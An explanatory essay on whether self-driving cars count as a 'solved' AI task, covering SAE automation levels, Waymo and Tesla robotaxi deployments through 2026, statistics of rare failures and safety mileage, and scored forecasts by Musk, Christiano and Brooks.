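# Self-driving cars as a comparison case for claims that AI has solved a hard task

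## What "self-driving" and "solved" mean, and why the two are discussed together

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, brakes and watches the road, with no person driving. People who follow AI disagree about whether engineers have solved the problem of building one. Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done still". Others hold that Waymo, the driverless-taxi arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, had essentially solved driving by 2024, and that the cars are absent from the roads mostly because of worries about legal liability.

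People often bring up self-driving cars when someone announces that AI has solved programming or mathematics, or will soon reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. They do so because driving is the hard AI task with the longest public record of working demonstrations, confident forecasts and late delivery. How useful the comparison is depends partly on facts about driving, many of which changed during 2026, and partly on what speakers mean by "self-driving" and "solved", since they often mean different things.

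### The six levels

SAE International, a society of automotive and aerospace engineers, sets out the standard vocabulary in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The taxonomy sorts driving systems by how the computer and the people divide the work of driving.

| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who takes over if it fails | Where it works | Example |
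|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person | Anywhere | A car with emergency braking that acts only for a moment |
| 1 | The person, with help on steering or speed | The person | Limited conditions | Cruise control that keeps a gap to the car ahead |
| 2 | The system steers and sets speed; the person watches and corrects | The person | Limited conditions | Combined steering and speed control on a freeway |
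| 3 | The system | A person who stays ready | Limited conditions | A traffic-jam feature for freeways |
| 4 | The system | The system | Limited conditions | A driverless taxi in one city |
| 5 | The system | The system | Anywhere a typical driver could manage | None at the start of 2026 |

The big difference is between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 system may hand the driving back to a person, who has to stay ready to take over, while a Level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe stop on its own, even if the person in the front seat is asleep. Under SAE's definition, even a Level 5 system doesn't have to drive in white-out snowstorms, on flooded roads or on glare ice, which stop human drivers too. Still, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he knew of nobody who claimed to have a Level 5 system.

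The manufacturer assigns the level, which records what the designers intend. SAE holds that no complete set of tests could verify it. A Level 4 prototype with an engineer in the driver's seat is still Level 4, and a Level 5 design that gets stuck on one particular road is still Level 5. A higher level doesn't imply a harder problem either. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system in open traffic and bad weather needs far better technology. So a company that announces Level 4 tells listeners that nobody in the car needs to drive, but almost nothing about how often the system fails.

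SAE avoids the term "self-driving". Some people use it when no driver is present, some when nobody is doing the driving, and some when a computer does any part of the driving, which would include much ordinary cruise control.

### Where the car may go, and who stands behind it

The operating domain of a system (SAE's full term is "operational design domain") is the roads, weather, speeds and hours its makers designed it for. Torrance, for example, was outside Waymo's Los Angeles service area until late October 2026, when the company extended the area down the coast as part of an expansion of nearly 250 square miles across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Such a boundary may mark where the technology stops working, but SAE notes that a company may also draw it for reasons of revenue or risk.

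A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver on board. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, began carrying the public in Las Vegas in September 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*).

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a driverless car's requests for help or suggests a path when the software cannot choose one. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote worker looks through the cameras, recognises the object as an empty bag and tells the system to drive on. The computer still does all the steering and braking. If the remote worker steered or braked in real time, that would be remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation.

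Brooks objects to robotaxi companies' reliance on remote staff, arguing that Level 4 was supposed to mean something better and that the services look like Level 4 to an onlooker but fall somewhat short of it. Brooks is wrong about the wording of the standard. In another of SAE's examples, unexpected roadworks halt a Level 4 vehicle until a remote worker gives it a new path. SAE would class the system as Level 3 only if it depended on a remote person to take over the driving when it failed. Brooks has a better case about what the public thought it was getting, and a better one still about money, since every remote worker reduces the saving from having no driver.

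A safety monitor is an employee who rides in the car and can stop it or take over. Tesla's taxis in Austin, Texas, carried one in the front passenger seat during 2025, and Brooks declined to rank the service with Waymo's in the scorecard. However, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by August 2026. By Tesla's own count, its taxis had driven more than one million miles without a monitor by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

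A disengagement occurs when a person on board takes over from the system, or when the system hands over control. For example, if a Level 3 car in a freeway jam meets emergency crews waving traffic towards an exit, the system alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes the wheel.

### How the phrase drifted

When Brooks began publishing predictions with dates attached in January 2018, a "self driving car" meant any car that operated without a driver on board or a remote driver sending it commands. People pictured a family car that would go where its owner told it, so nobody in the household would have to drive. Brooks writes that the phrase now refers to taxi services that feel like Uber or Lyft without the driver.

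The change affected Tesla's customers. Brooks recalls that many paid in advance for driving software because they expected to send their own cars out as taxis. In 2024 the company announced that the taxi service would use a specially built vehicle.

Brooks's account needs qualifying because he also says that people in 2018 took the phrase to imply Level 4, which has always allowed limits of place and weather. SAE first issued its levels in 2014, so engineers were familiar with the idea of a driverless car confined to certain streets well before robotaxis became common. The meaning shifted mostly in what the public hoped for and executives promised. Who owns the car and who stands by to help it also changed.

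The drift makes old predictions hard to score. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in Brooks's words, "looks and feels like this". Brooks did not simply mark the prediction wrong, because remote staff supported the cars and passengers had a narrower choice of stopping places than with a human driver. Instead the scorecard has a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but differ from what everyone expected. One can read this as changing the standard after the fact, or as a response to companies that had already changed it.

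### A short chronology

- 1986: Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a truck that drove itself on roads.
- 2004: DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. None finished.
- 2005–2007: A Stanford team won the second desert race, and a Carnegie Mellon team won a later contest among moving traffic on mock city streets.
- 2009: Google started the project that became Waymo, a date given in Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*.
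- 2017: Waymo began to test cars on public roads near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat.
- 2020: Waymo opened such rides to the general public in the Phoenix area.
- December 2024: General Motors closed Cruise, an early leader in San Francisco, about a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.
- June 2025: Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin, with safety monitors.
- September 2026: Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which made 14 cities by the count of Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and then Las Vegas.
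- December 2026: Waymo and Tesla both run robotaxis inside set boundaries. Waymo has no driverless freeway rides at present, having suspended them nationwide by 17 November, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

### Six tests of "solved"

Someone who calls driving solved could have any of these in mind:

1. The system works in a demonstration.
2. It runs in a limited area with no driver or safety monitor on board.
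3. It fails less often than people do.
4. It needs no human help standing by.
5. It costs less than a human driver.
6. It works wherever people drive.

The tests do not have to be passed in order. A company can send out cars with nobody on board before they are as safe as human drivers, which passes the second test but fails the third. Improving on one test can also mean doing worse on another. If a company keeps its cars off the hardest roads, its crash record will probably improve, but it moves further from driving wherever people drive. If it hires more remote staff, the cars get stuck for less time, but it spends more on wages.

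*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses figures from the state's utilities regulator for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day. That is well beyond a demonstration, so it clearly passes the second test. Over the quarter, though, the company also logged 161,824 stops at which its remote team helped a car. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one for roughly every 200 miles driven, so the system fails the fourth test. It also fails the sixth, because Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and FutureSearch reports that California's motor vehicle department restricted its freeway driving again on 11 November. Waymo had also scheduled commercial service in London for September, but Popa found in the middle of that month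 that it had no permit yet. The missing permit shows that the service was not available, but not that the software could not handle London. Ride counts cannot settle the third and fifth tests, which need crash rates for comparable human driving and a full account of costs.

In a June 2025 interview, Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said that "either you need a human driver behind the wheel, or you don't", and that everything else is nuance. This is close to the second test, which Waymo passes, though Dolgov did not go on to call driving solved and declined to predict when Level 5 would arrive. Karpathy rides in Waymo's cars all the time and speaks warmly of them, but by "done" he means self-driving at such a scale that people no longer need a driver's licence, which takes in the fifth and sixth tests. The two could therefore agree on the facts about every ride, remote stop and closed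 freeway and still give opposite answers about whether driving is solved.

### The form of the comparison

People who compare driving with other AI tasks usually point out that driving once looked finished, or nearly finished, when it wasn't. They argue that we should also doubt a claim that another task is finished if it's based on evidence that looks just as good as the evidence for driving did. A common version compares programming now with driving in 2017, when car executives were promising driverless cars within a few years. Sceptics about AGI extend the argument to intellectual work in general.

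The argument is reasonable, but it can fail in several ways. "Finished" has to mean the same thing for both tasks. The comparison isn't valid if driving fails because it does not work everywhere, while programming passes because it works in a demonstration. The evidence also has to be similar in kind, since one smooth ride on a chosen route and a year of public service support very different conclusions. Finally, whatever held driving back must hold back the other task too. If the trouble was rare and unfamiliar situations in which a mistake can kill someone, the lesson applies to work with the same property, but perhaps not to work where a person can throw away a bad answer and ask again. If the trouble was mostly liability and permits, as those who think Waymo solved driving by 2024 tend to say, we can learn about the pace of adoption from the history of self-driving cars, but little about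 what AI can do.

The truth of the premise that driving "was not" finished also depends on the date. At the end of 2025, a writer could cite the safety monitors in Tesla's Austin taxis, but nine months later that example no longer applied. The remote staff and the freeway restrictions remained in the autumn of 2026, so the premise still holds on the fourth and sixth tests. On the second test, it was already out of date when Karpathy spoke.

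## Demonstrations, and the arithmetic of rare failures

A demonstration is a small sample of what a system does. Suppose one car completes 99 trips in 100 without trouble, and another completes 99,999 in 100,000. Someone who rides once in each will almost certainly see no failures, and so can't tell which car fails a thousand times as often. At the usual 95% confidence level, one flawless ride rules out only systems that fail on more than 95% of their trips. Ten flawless rides in a row rule out failure rates above about 26%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes roughly 300.

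A 1% failure rate would be fine for many products, but it matters for cars because some failures kill people, and because a taxi service makes so many trips that even unlikely failures happen every day. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), so a 1% failure rate would mean more than 5,000 bad rides a week.

We can often learn more from a failed demonstration than from a successful one, because a reliable system rarely fails during a demonstration. The early history of driverless vehicles includes both kinds.

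### Across America, through the desert and around Palo Alto

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a Pontiac minivan that steered itself. A camera below the rear-view mirror filmed the road, including lane markings, kerbs and oil spots. A program called RALPH worked out from the video where the road went, and an electric motor turned the steering wheel. Jochem recalled the seven-day trip in *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015). The team had built the system in about four months for under $20,000. It steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles between Pittsburgh and San Diego, or 98.2%.

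The humans worked the throttle and brake throughout, according to Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, and steered for the remaining 52 miles, about one mile in every 55. On SAE's scale, a system that only steers is Level 1. The planned route also ran mostly along interstate highways, which have no traffic lights and hardly any pedestrians. We can't tell from the 98.2% how often the humans had to take over the steering, because the 52 miles could be a few long stretches of roadworks or hundreds of short corrections.

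The researchers were cautious. Pomerleau later recalled, in a Carnegie Mellon University article, that the team had put fully autonomous driving "10–20 years out", which meant 2015 at the latest. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public five years later, in 2020.

The three DARPA races of 2004 to 2007 were harder tests, because the vehicles had to do all the driving with nobody on board. The first course was 142 miles long, through the Mojave Desert, and the best of the fifteen finalists, Carnegie Mellon's, got a little over seven miles. So many failures in one day could hardly be bad luck. In October 2005, five vehicles finished another desert course, this one 132 miles long, with Stanford's taking just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 finalists went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

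For the 2007 race, DARPA moved to a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic law among several dozen cars with human drivers. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and officials could stop any vehicle by radio. Even under those conditions, only six of the eleven finalists completed a single run of about 60 miles, with Carnegie Mellon's coming first. Still, progress had been very fast, and it's easy to see why people thought the remaining problems would soon be solved.

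Andrej Karpathy's ride went better than any of these. Karpathy, a deep learning researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that a friend at what is now Waymo had arranged a ride around Palo Alto. He said the car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close.

Karpathy put the ride in "2014 or something like that", though he also placed it around the time he joined Tesla, in 2017. On either date, the public still had to wait years for a driverless ride. He now describes himself as very unimpressed by demos. He trusts a demo least when someone has prepared it to show him, and a little more when he can interact with it himself, but even then he wants to see the product in ordinary use.

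### The march of nines

Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, cuts failures tenfold. Karpathy thinks each further nine takes the same amount of work. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three during his five years there, or roughly one every two years.

The timeline in the table starts with a demonstration that works 90% of the time. Each additional nine of reliability (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) is assumed to take two years. The weekly figures are for a service that provides 500,000 rides a week, about as many as Waymo.

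| Nines | Trips without failure | Failures per 1,000 trips | Failures per week | Years after the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 99% | 10 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1 | 500 | 4 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.1 | 50 | 6 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.01 | 5 | 8 |

The first two years of work remove 90 failures from every 1,000 trips, and the last two years remove less than a tenth of one failure. Passengers would notice only the early progress. At three nines, or 99.9% of trips without a failure, someone who takes two rides a day would experience a failure about once every 500 days. The car would seem finished to that person with four of the eight years of work remaining.

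How many nines self-driving cars have reached depends heavily on what counts as a failure, which Karpathy doesn't specify. If every stop where Waymo's remote staff help a car counts, there are about four failures per 100 California rides, which puts Waymo between one nine and two. Waymo reports about 0.01 crashes with a serious injury per million miles. If only those crashes count, and rides are about five miles long, there would be one failure in roughly 20 million rides, or seven nines.

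### Does each nine really cost the same?

Karpathy's claim that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is a rule of thumb. It comes from his experience at one company, and he wasn't sure whether the company had gained two nines or three while he was there.

The closest thing to public data is Waymo's published safety figures, which are largely inconclusive. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 220 million miles, up to the end of March. The figure was still 82% three months and about 50 million miles later. If the cars had been ten times safer over those extra miles, the overall reduction would have risen to about 85%. So Waymo did not gain a nine (a tenfold improvement) on injuries in that quarter, but someone who expects a nine every two years wouldn't have predicted one in three months. The measure is also a poor gauge of the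 software because it counts crashes regardless of fault, and other people will still run into Waymo's cars however good the software becomes.

Later nines are likely to cost more, because engineers need to see failures to fix them. A fleet has to make 10,000 trips to produce ten failures at three nines, and a million at five nines. A company can keep each nine from costing more than the last only if it finds failures more cheaply as they become rarer, for instance by simulating them, or if paying passengers cover the cost of the extra trips.

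Fixes can fail too. Freeway construction zones seem to be one of Waymo's "pockets of behavior that need patching", as Karpathy put it. According to Sataua, incidents in May 2026 led to the freeway suspension that ended in July, and Waymo took corrective action. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. These incidents prompted California's November restriction. Waymo told Sataua that they caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a crash rate.

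But nines may come faster in future. Patel suggested in the interview that driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense from nothing, which newer AI models largely already have. Karpathy wasn't convinced, and answered that those models still have a lot of gaps. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, disputes Karpathy's broader assumption that AI will keep advancing at about its past pace, arguing that AI already speeds up AI research and will do so more as it improves. This objection undermines any forecast that converts nines into years at Tesla's old rate, including the last column of the table, though each nine could still take the same amount of work, with AI doing more of it each year.

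### How many clean miles are enough

How far must a fleet drive without a particular kind of failure before we can conclude that the rate of such failures is below a given level?

Call the chance of a failure in any one mile F. The chance of getting through one mile safely is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles in a row is (1 − F)^n. We want n to be large enough that a fleet with a failure rate of F would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

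(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so n is about 3/F. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million miles, a fleet needs to drive about three million miles without one.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. In the US, 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013 over nearly three trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

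That is the easy case, because it assumes nobody dies and shows only that the cars are no worse than people. If one person dies, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion, and if two die, it needs about 580 million.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to show a modest improvement. If the cars' death rate were really 20% below that of human drivers, about five billion miles would give an even chance of showing it at 95% confidence, and an 80% chance would take more than 11 billion. The numbers are so large because luck can easily hide a small difference between two rates. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles to show.

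Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles:

| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
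| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by SAE, objects that RAND, like the companies Mobileye and Volvo, relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is right about large improvements. For an 80% improvement, RAND's formula gives about 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million clean miles it takes just to match human drivers. But the objection doesn't affect the 275 million, which doesn't depend on the bell curve, and it makes little difference to the 11 billion, because a fleet that drove that many miles would see about 100 deaths, enough for the bell curve to work well.

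### The miles that Waymo has now driven

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered 1.3 million miles in six years of testing. Waymo now drives that far in less than three days. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and at about 50 million miles a quarter, it must have passed 275 million in July.

This growth has made some pessimistic estimates out of date. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, the safety engineer Philip Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years without a death to match the average human driver. He used the same formula, rounded to 300 million miles. Koopman noted that his estimate assumed the current rate of driving, and that rate then rose more than tenfold. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing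 list for safety engineers, made a similar point about RAND's figure of 8.8 billion miles. RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to drive that far, but 100,000 cars could do it in 14, even if each drove for only an hour a day, 250 days a year.

The argument that nobody can drive enough miles therefore no longer holds for injuries. Waymo has driven well over the 161 million miles that RAND required to show a 20% reduction, and it reports an 82% reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* also found an 81% reduction over about 50 million driverless miles.

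For deaths, the 275 million miles are enough only if nobody died in a crash during them, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths. It includes them under "serious injury or worse" and says it hasn't yet driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths alone.

Waymo may not need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take more than 50 years at the present pace, to show that it has reduced deaths. If it has cut them by 80%, about as much as injuries, some 580 million miles would probably be enough. Over that distance, human drivers at the national rate would cause about six deaths, and Waymo's cars would be involved in one or two. Waymo should reach that distance around the end of 2027, or sooner if it keeps growing.

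All of these calculations use the national death rate as the standard, which favors Waymo in at least one way. The national figure includes drunk drivers and old cars, and Koopman notes that new cars like Waymo's are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average, because crash rates vary so much from place to place. The standard also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the US rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

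More seriously, the formula assumes that the car doesn't change. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so it's hard to draw firm conclusions from earlier versions' miles. Waymo pools data across releases because splitting it would leave too little on each. If a version covered 100 million miles in six months without a death, that record alone would show only that it causes fewer than three deaths per 100 million miles, a limit nearly three times the human rate. Koopman points out that an update meant to fix one fault can introduce another, and miles driven before the update can't rule that out. I think pooling is still reasonable for judging the company's overall record, but it gives weaker evidence about future software.

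Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release. They were right about deaths. Waymo released its cars on other grounds, and most of the miles that now count as evidence came afterwards, on public streets.

### Which other tasks are like this

Karpathy thinks that a large gap between demonstration and product appears wherever the consequences of failure are too serious, and that in many jobs they aren't. Software includes both kinds of work. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program to an AI and accepts the result without much scrutiny, often for a small personal project, and a mistake does little harm. In production code, a single mistake could expose the personal details of hundreds of millions of people.

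Patel put the rate for human drivers at about one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years of driving. He argued that an AI writing code all day would get through the equivalent of seven years' work much sooner, so it would make serious mistakes more often even if it were as reliable per unit of work as a good driver.

It also matters whether anybody catches a failure before it does harm. A passenger can't try a left turn, inspect the result and discard it, but a mathematician can do that with a proof if a computer can check it. A system that produced one correct proof in 100 attempts would be useful, because the checker would discard the other 99. The correct proof would also be a finished product, whereas after one perfect ride around Palo Alto, the car still had to drive the next passenger safely.

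How soon people notice an AI system's errors can therefore depend on how they use it. If it suggests drug doses to a doctor who checks every one, its errors show up early and do little harm. If a hospital lets it set doses unattended, most patients will be fine, and the staff may need to see thousands of cases before they notice that anything is wrong.

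## Forecasts and bets, scored against what happened

Like Karpathy, many people saw an early driverless car, concluded that the product was close, and said so in public. Some gave dates, and a few bet money. Anyone can score a forecast that names an event and a date, but the score means more if the forecaster also gave a probability. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who called it certain was wrong, but one who gave it a 30% chance may not have been.

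### Twenty predictions from the car industry

Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions, recorded in 2017, by senior executives about when driverless cars would arrive. By the start of 2026, eighteen of the deadlines had passed, some by as much as seven years. Brooks found that none of those eighteen predictions had come true, even late. Some companies had withdrawn their predictions.

The eighteen executives' predictions weren't independent, because every company was waiting for much the same advances in software. If the predictions had been independent, each with an even chance of being right, all eighteen would have missed only about once in 262,000 tries. Even with a 20% chance each, all would have missed less than 2% of the time. But if one missing advance held every company back, we learn little more from eighteen misses than from one. The chart is good evidence that the industry announced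 dates it couldn't keep, but weaker evidence of how unreasonable those dates were when the executives chose them.

Brooks is also a strict judge, since he doesn't count a taxi service as driverless if remote staff help the cars. A more lenient judge might mark some of the predictions as late rather than unfulfilled.

### Musk's promises

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has forecast self-driving on earnings calls, at company events and in interviews, often enough that we can track how his predicted dates changed.

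| When Musk said it | What he forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Missed |
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without a single human touch | Missed. In February 2018 he gave it another three to six months, and missed again |
| February 2019 | By the end of the year, a Tesla would pick up its owner in a car park and drive the whole trip unaided | Missed. Musk had said he was certain |
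| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Missed. Tesla's taxi service opened in June 2025 |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5 within the year | Missed |
| January 2025 | A paid service in Austin in June, with nobody supervising | Tesla opened the service in June, with safety monitors |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of the year | Missed |
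| September 2025 | No safety monitors by the end of the year | Missed by between one month and eight |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to a half of the US by the end of the year | Not yet due. In early December Tesla had driverless service in eight metropolitan areas, all in Texas and Florida |

The September 2025 promise has a range because Tesla acted on it gradually. Some Austin cars began carrying passengers without a monitor in January 2026, but Bonk didn't report until August that the whole fleet seemed to be running without one.

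Musk has kept some promises. In June 2025 he said a new Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's house by the 28th, and it did. In January 2026 he said that in April Tesla would start making the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and it did, though very slowly. Both promises looked only weeks or months ahead and were about things Tesla could largely decide to do. He has done much worse at predicting when the software would be good enough to drive everywhere.

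In a 2017 TED talk, he pointed out that nobody would be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashed even once in a thousand trips. He still expected people to be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years.

In his newest forecast, on 3 December 2026, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's driverless systems would work "everywhere on Earth next year", according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026). Forecasts made with 99% confidence should be wrong about once in a hundred times. Between 2018 and 2023, Musk said almost every year that full autonomy would come that year or the next, and it never did. The technology is much closer now, so his record doesn't prove him wrong this time, but he has predicted "next year" too often for us to learn from his forecast when full autonomy will arrive.

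The forecast will also be hard to score, because "work" could mean that the software can drive in every country or that Tesla offers rides there, which would require every government's approval. Ehsan notes that this was Musk's personal forecast, not company guidance. A few minutes later, when a shareholder asked about buying a Cybercab, Musk was much more cautious, saying that Tesla had to be careful about expanding.

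In 2023 investors sued Tesla, alleging that Musk had misled them about when its cars would drive themselves. A judge dismissed the suit in September 2024, agreeing with Tesla's lawyers that his statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism.

### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left a much better record. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50–60% by mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018.

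In early 2016 Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023, and he lost. He wrote that month that the first service that might have counted was Waymo's in Phoenix, in 2022. Other services were running or about to open, but he thought ten cities still looked at least a couple of years away.

At even odds, a bettor who sees a 60% chance of winning expects to gain $20 on each $100 staked. Christiano accepted this thin margin because he wanted to put his view on record and make as many bets as he could. In hindsight he thought the evidence available in 2016 justified a probability of 30–40%. At 35%, he would have expected to lose $30 on each $100 bet.

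He added that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, which sounds odd, because the event didn't happen and 10% was closer. The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, shows what he meant. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better:

- A forecast of 60% scores 0.6² = 0.36.
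- A forecast of 35% scores 0.35² ≈ 0.12.
- A forecast of 10% scores 0.1² = 0.01.

On a single event that doesn't happen, the lowest forecast always scores best, even if it was a bad estimate. Over many similar events, a forecaster who says p when the true chance is q does worse than a perfect forecaster by an average of (p − q)². If the true chance was 35%, forecasts of 60% and 10% were both 25 points off and would score equally badly in the long run. We can't observe the true chance, so Christiano's 30–40% remains a judgement. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he pointed out that chance events had affected the outcome, including the pandemic, which set back taxi services of every kind.

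The dozen bets also amount to little more than one result, because nearly all of them depended on the same event.

### When Waymo reached ten cities

After Christiano lost the bet, a reader asked whether he would take it again at the same odds with a deadline of July 2028, and he said yes. He estimated a 50% chance that within about two and a half years, or by roughly January 2026, a member of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities. He had first written two years but changed it within a minute of posting, which he cited as a sign of how uncertain the estimate was.

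Waymo reached ten cities in 2026, but the date depends on what counts as a city and what counts as open to the public. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) put the total at ten metropolitan areas after the company admitted its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio* (2026) gives the date as 24 February. Orlando is too small to be among the fifty largest cities, and without it the tenth was Nashville, which opened on 7 April, according to Panzer's *Waymo Starts Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in Nashville* (2026). The first riders in all five cities needed invitations, which in the February launch Waymo sent to selected people who had downloaded its app.

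Waymo stopped requiring invitations one city at a time. It opened to everyone in Miami and Orlando in April, according to *Florida's New Way to Ride* (Waymo, 2026). Nashville followed on 25 June and, according to Waymo's announcement, Dallas on 4 August. Waymo opened Houston on 20 August (Waymo, 2026), and San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October.

| Who can ride | Any US city | Only the fifty largest |
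|---|---|---|
| People Waymo invites | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Anyone with the app | 20 August 2026 | 14 October 2026 |

The right-hand column could change because of San Jose, one of the country's largest cities, which Waymo's San Francisco service had reached by November 2025. If San Jose counts separately, the dates for the fifty largest cities become 24 February and 20 August. The bottom row could change because people in Austin and Atlanta book through Uber and can't be sure of getting a Waymo. If those two cities don't count, both dates for "anyone with the app" become 14 October.

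Christiano's own usage suggests the stricter rule, which excludes cities where riders need an invitation. In July 2023, some people in San Francisco could already ride with Waymo or its rival Cruise after joining a waiting list, yet he described Waymo as only close to offering public rides there. Under that rule, reaching ten cities took a little over three years from his 2023 forecast, which was somewhat later than his median but well before the July 2028 deadline. If invitation-only cities count, it took two and a half years, and his median was off by a month or two.

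One nearly correct forecast suggests that in 2023 an outsider with public information could estimate the industry's pace reasonably well, though it doesn't show that someone is a good forecaster. Christiano had also set a harder condition, that the service should cover more than half of the commutes in each city, which some of the original bets included. His median for that was about three and a half years, or early 2027.

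Waymo accurately forecast its expansion into new cities. In *Safe, Routine, Ready* (November 2025), it said it would open Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to riders in 2026, and it had done so by 24 February. It was less accurate about demand, supply or both. In February its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said Waymo was on track to give more than a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In October it was giving a little over half a million.

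### Scoring the sceptics by the same rule

The executives said that things would happen *by* a date, so delays count against them. In January 2018 Brooks mostly predicted that things would happen *no earlier than* a date, so only an early success can count against those predictions.

| What Brooks predicted | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Disputed. Waymo opened to the public in 2020, but in Phoenix's suburbs |
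| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Correct. Waymo reached ten in 2026, and people don't drive its taxis at other times |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Not yet due. Waymo was in about 15 cities in late 2026 |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Disputed. San Francisco had something close to it by the end of 2024 |

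The last prediction matters most, because free choice of stops makes a robotaxi comparable to an ordinary taxi. Brooks concedes that San Francisco's service came eight years early, but doesn't count it because of the remote staff.

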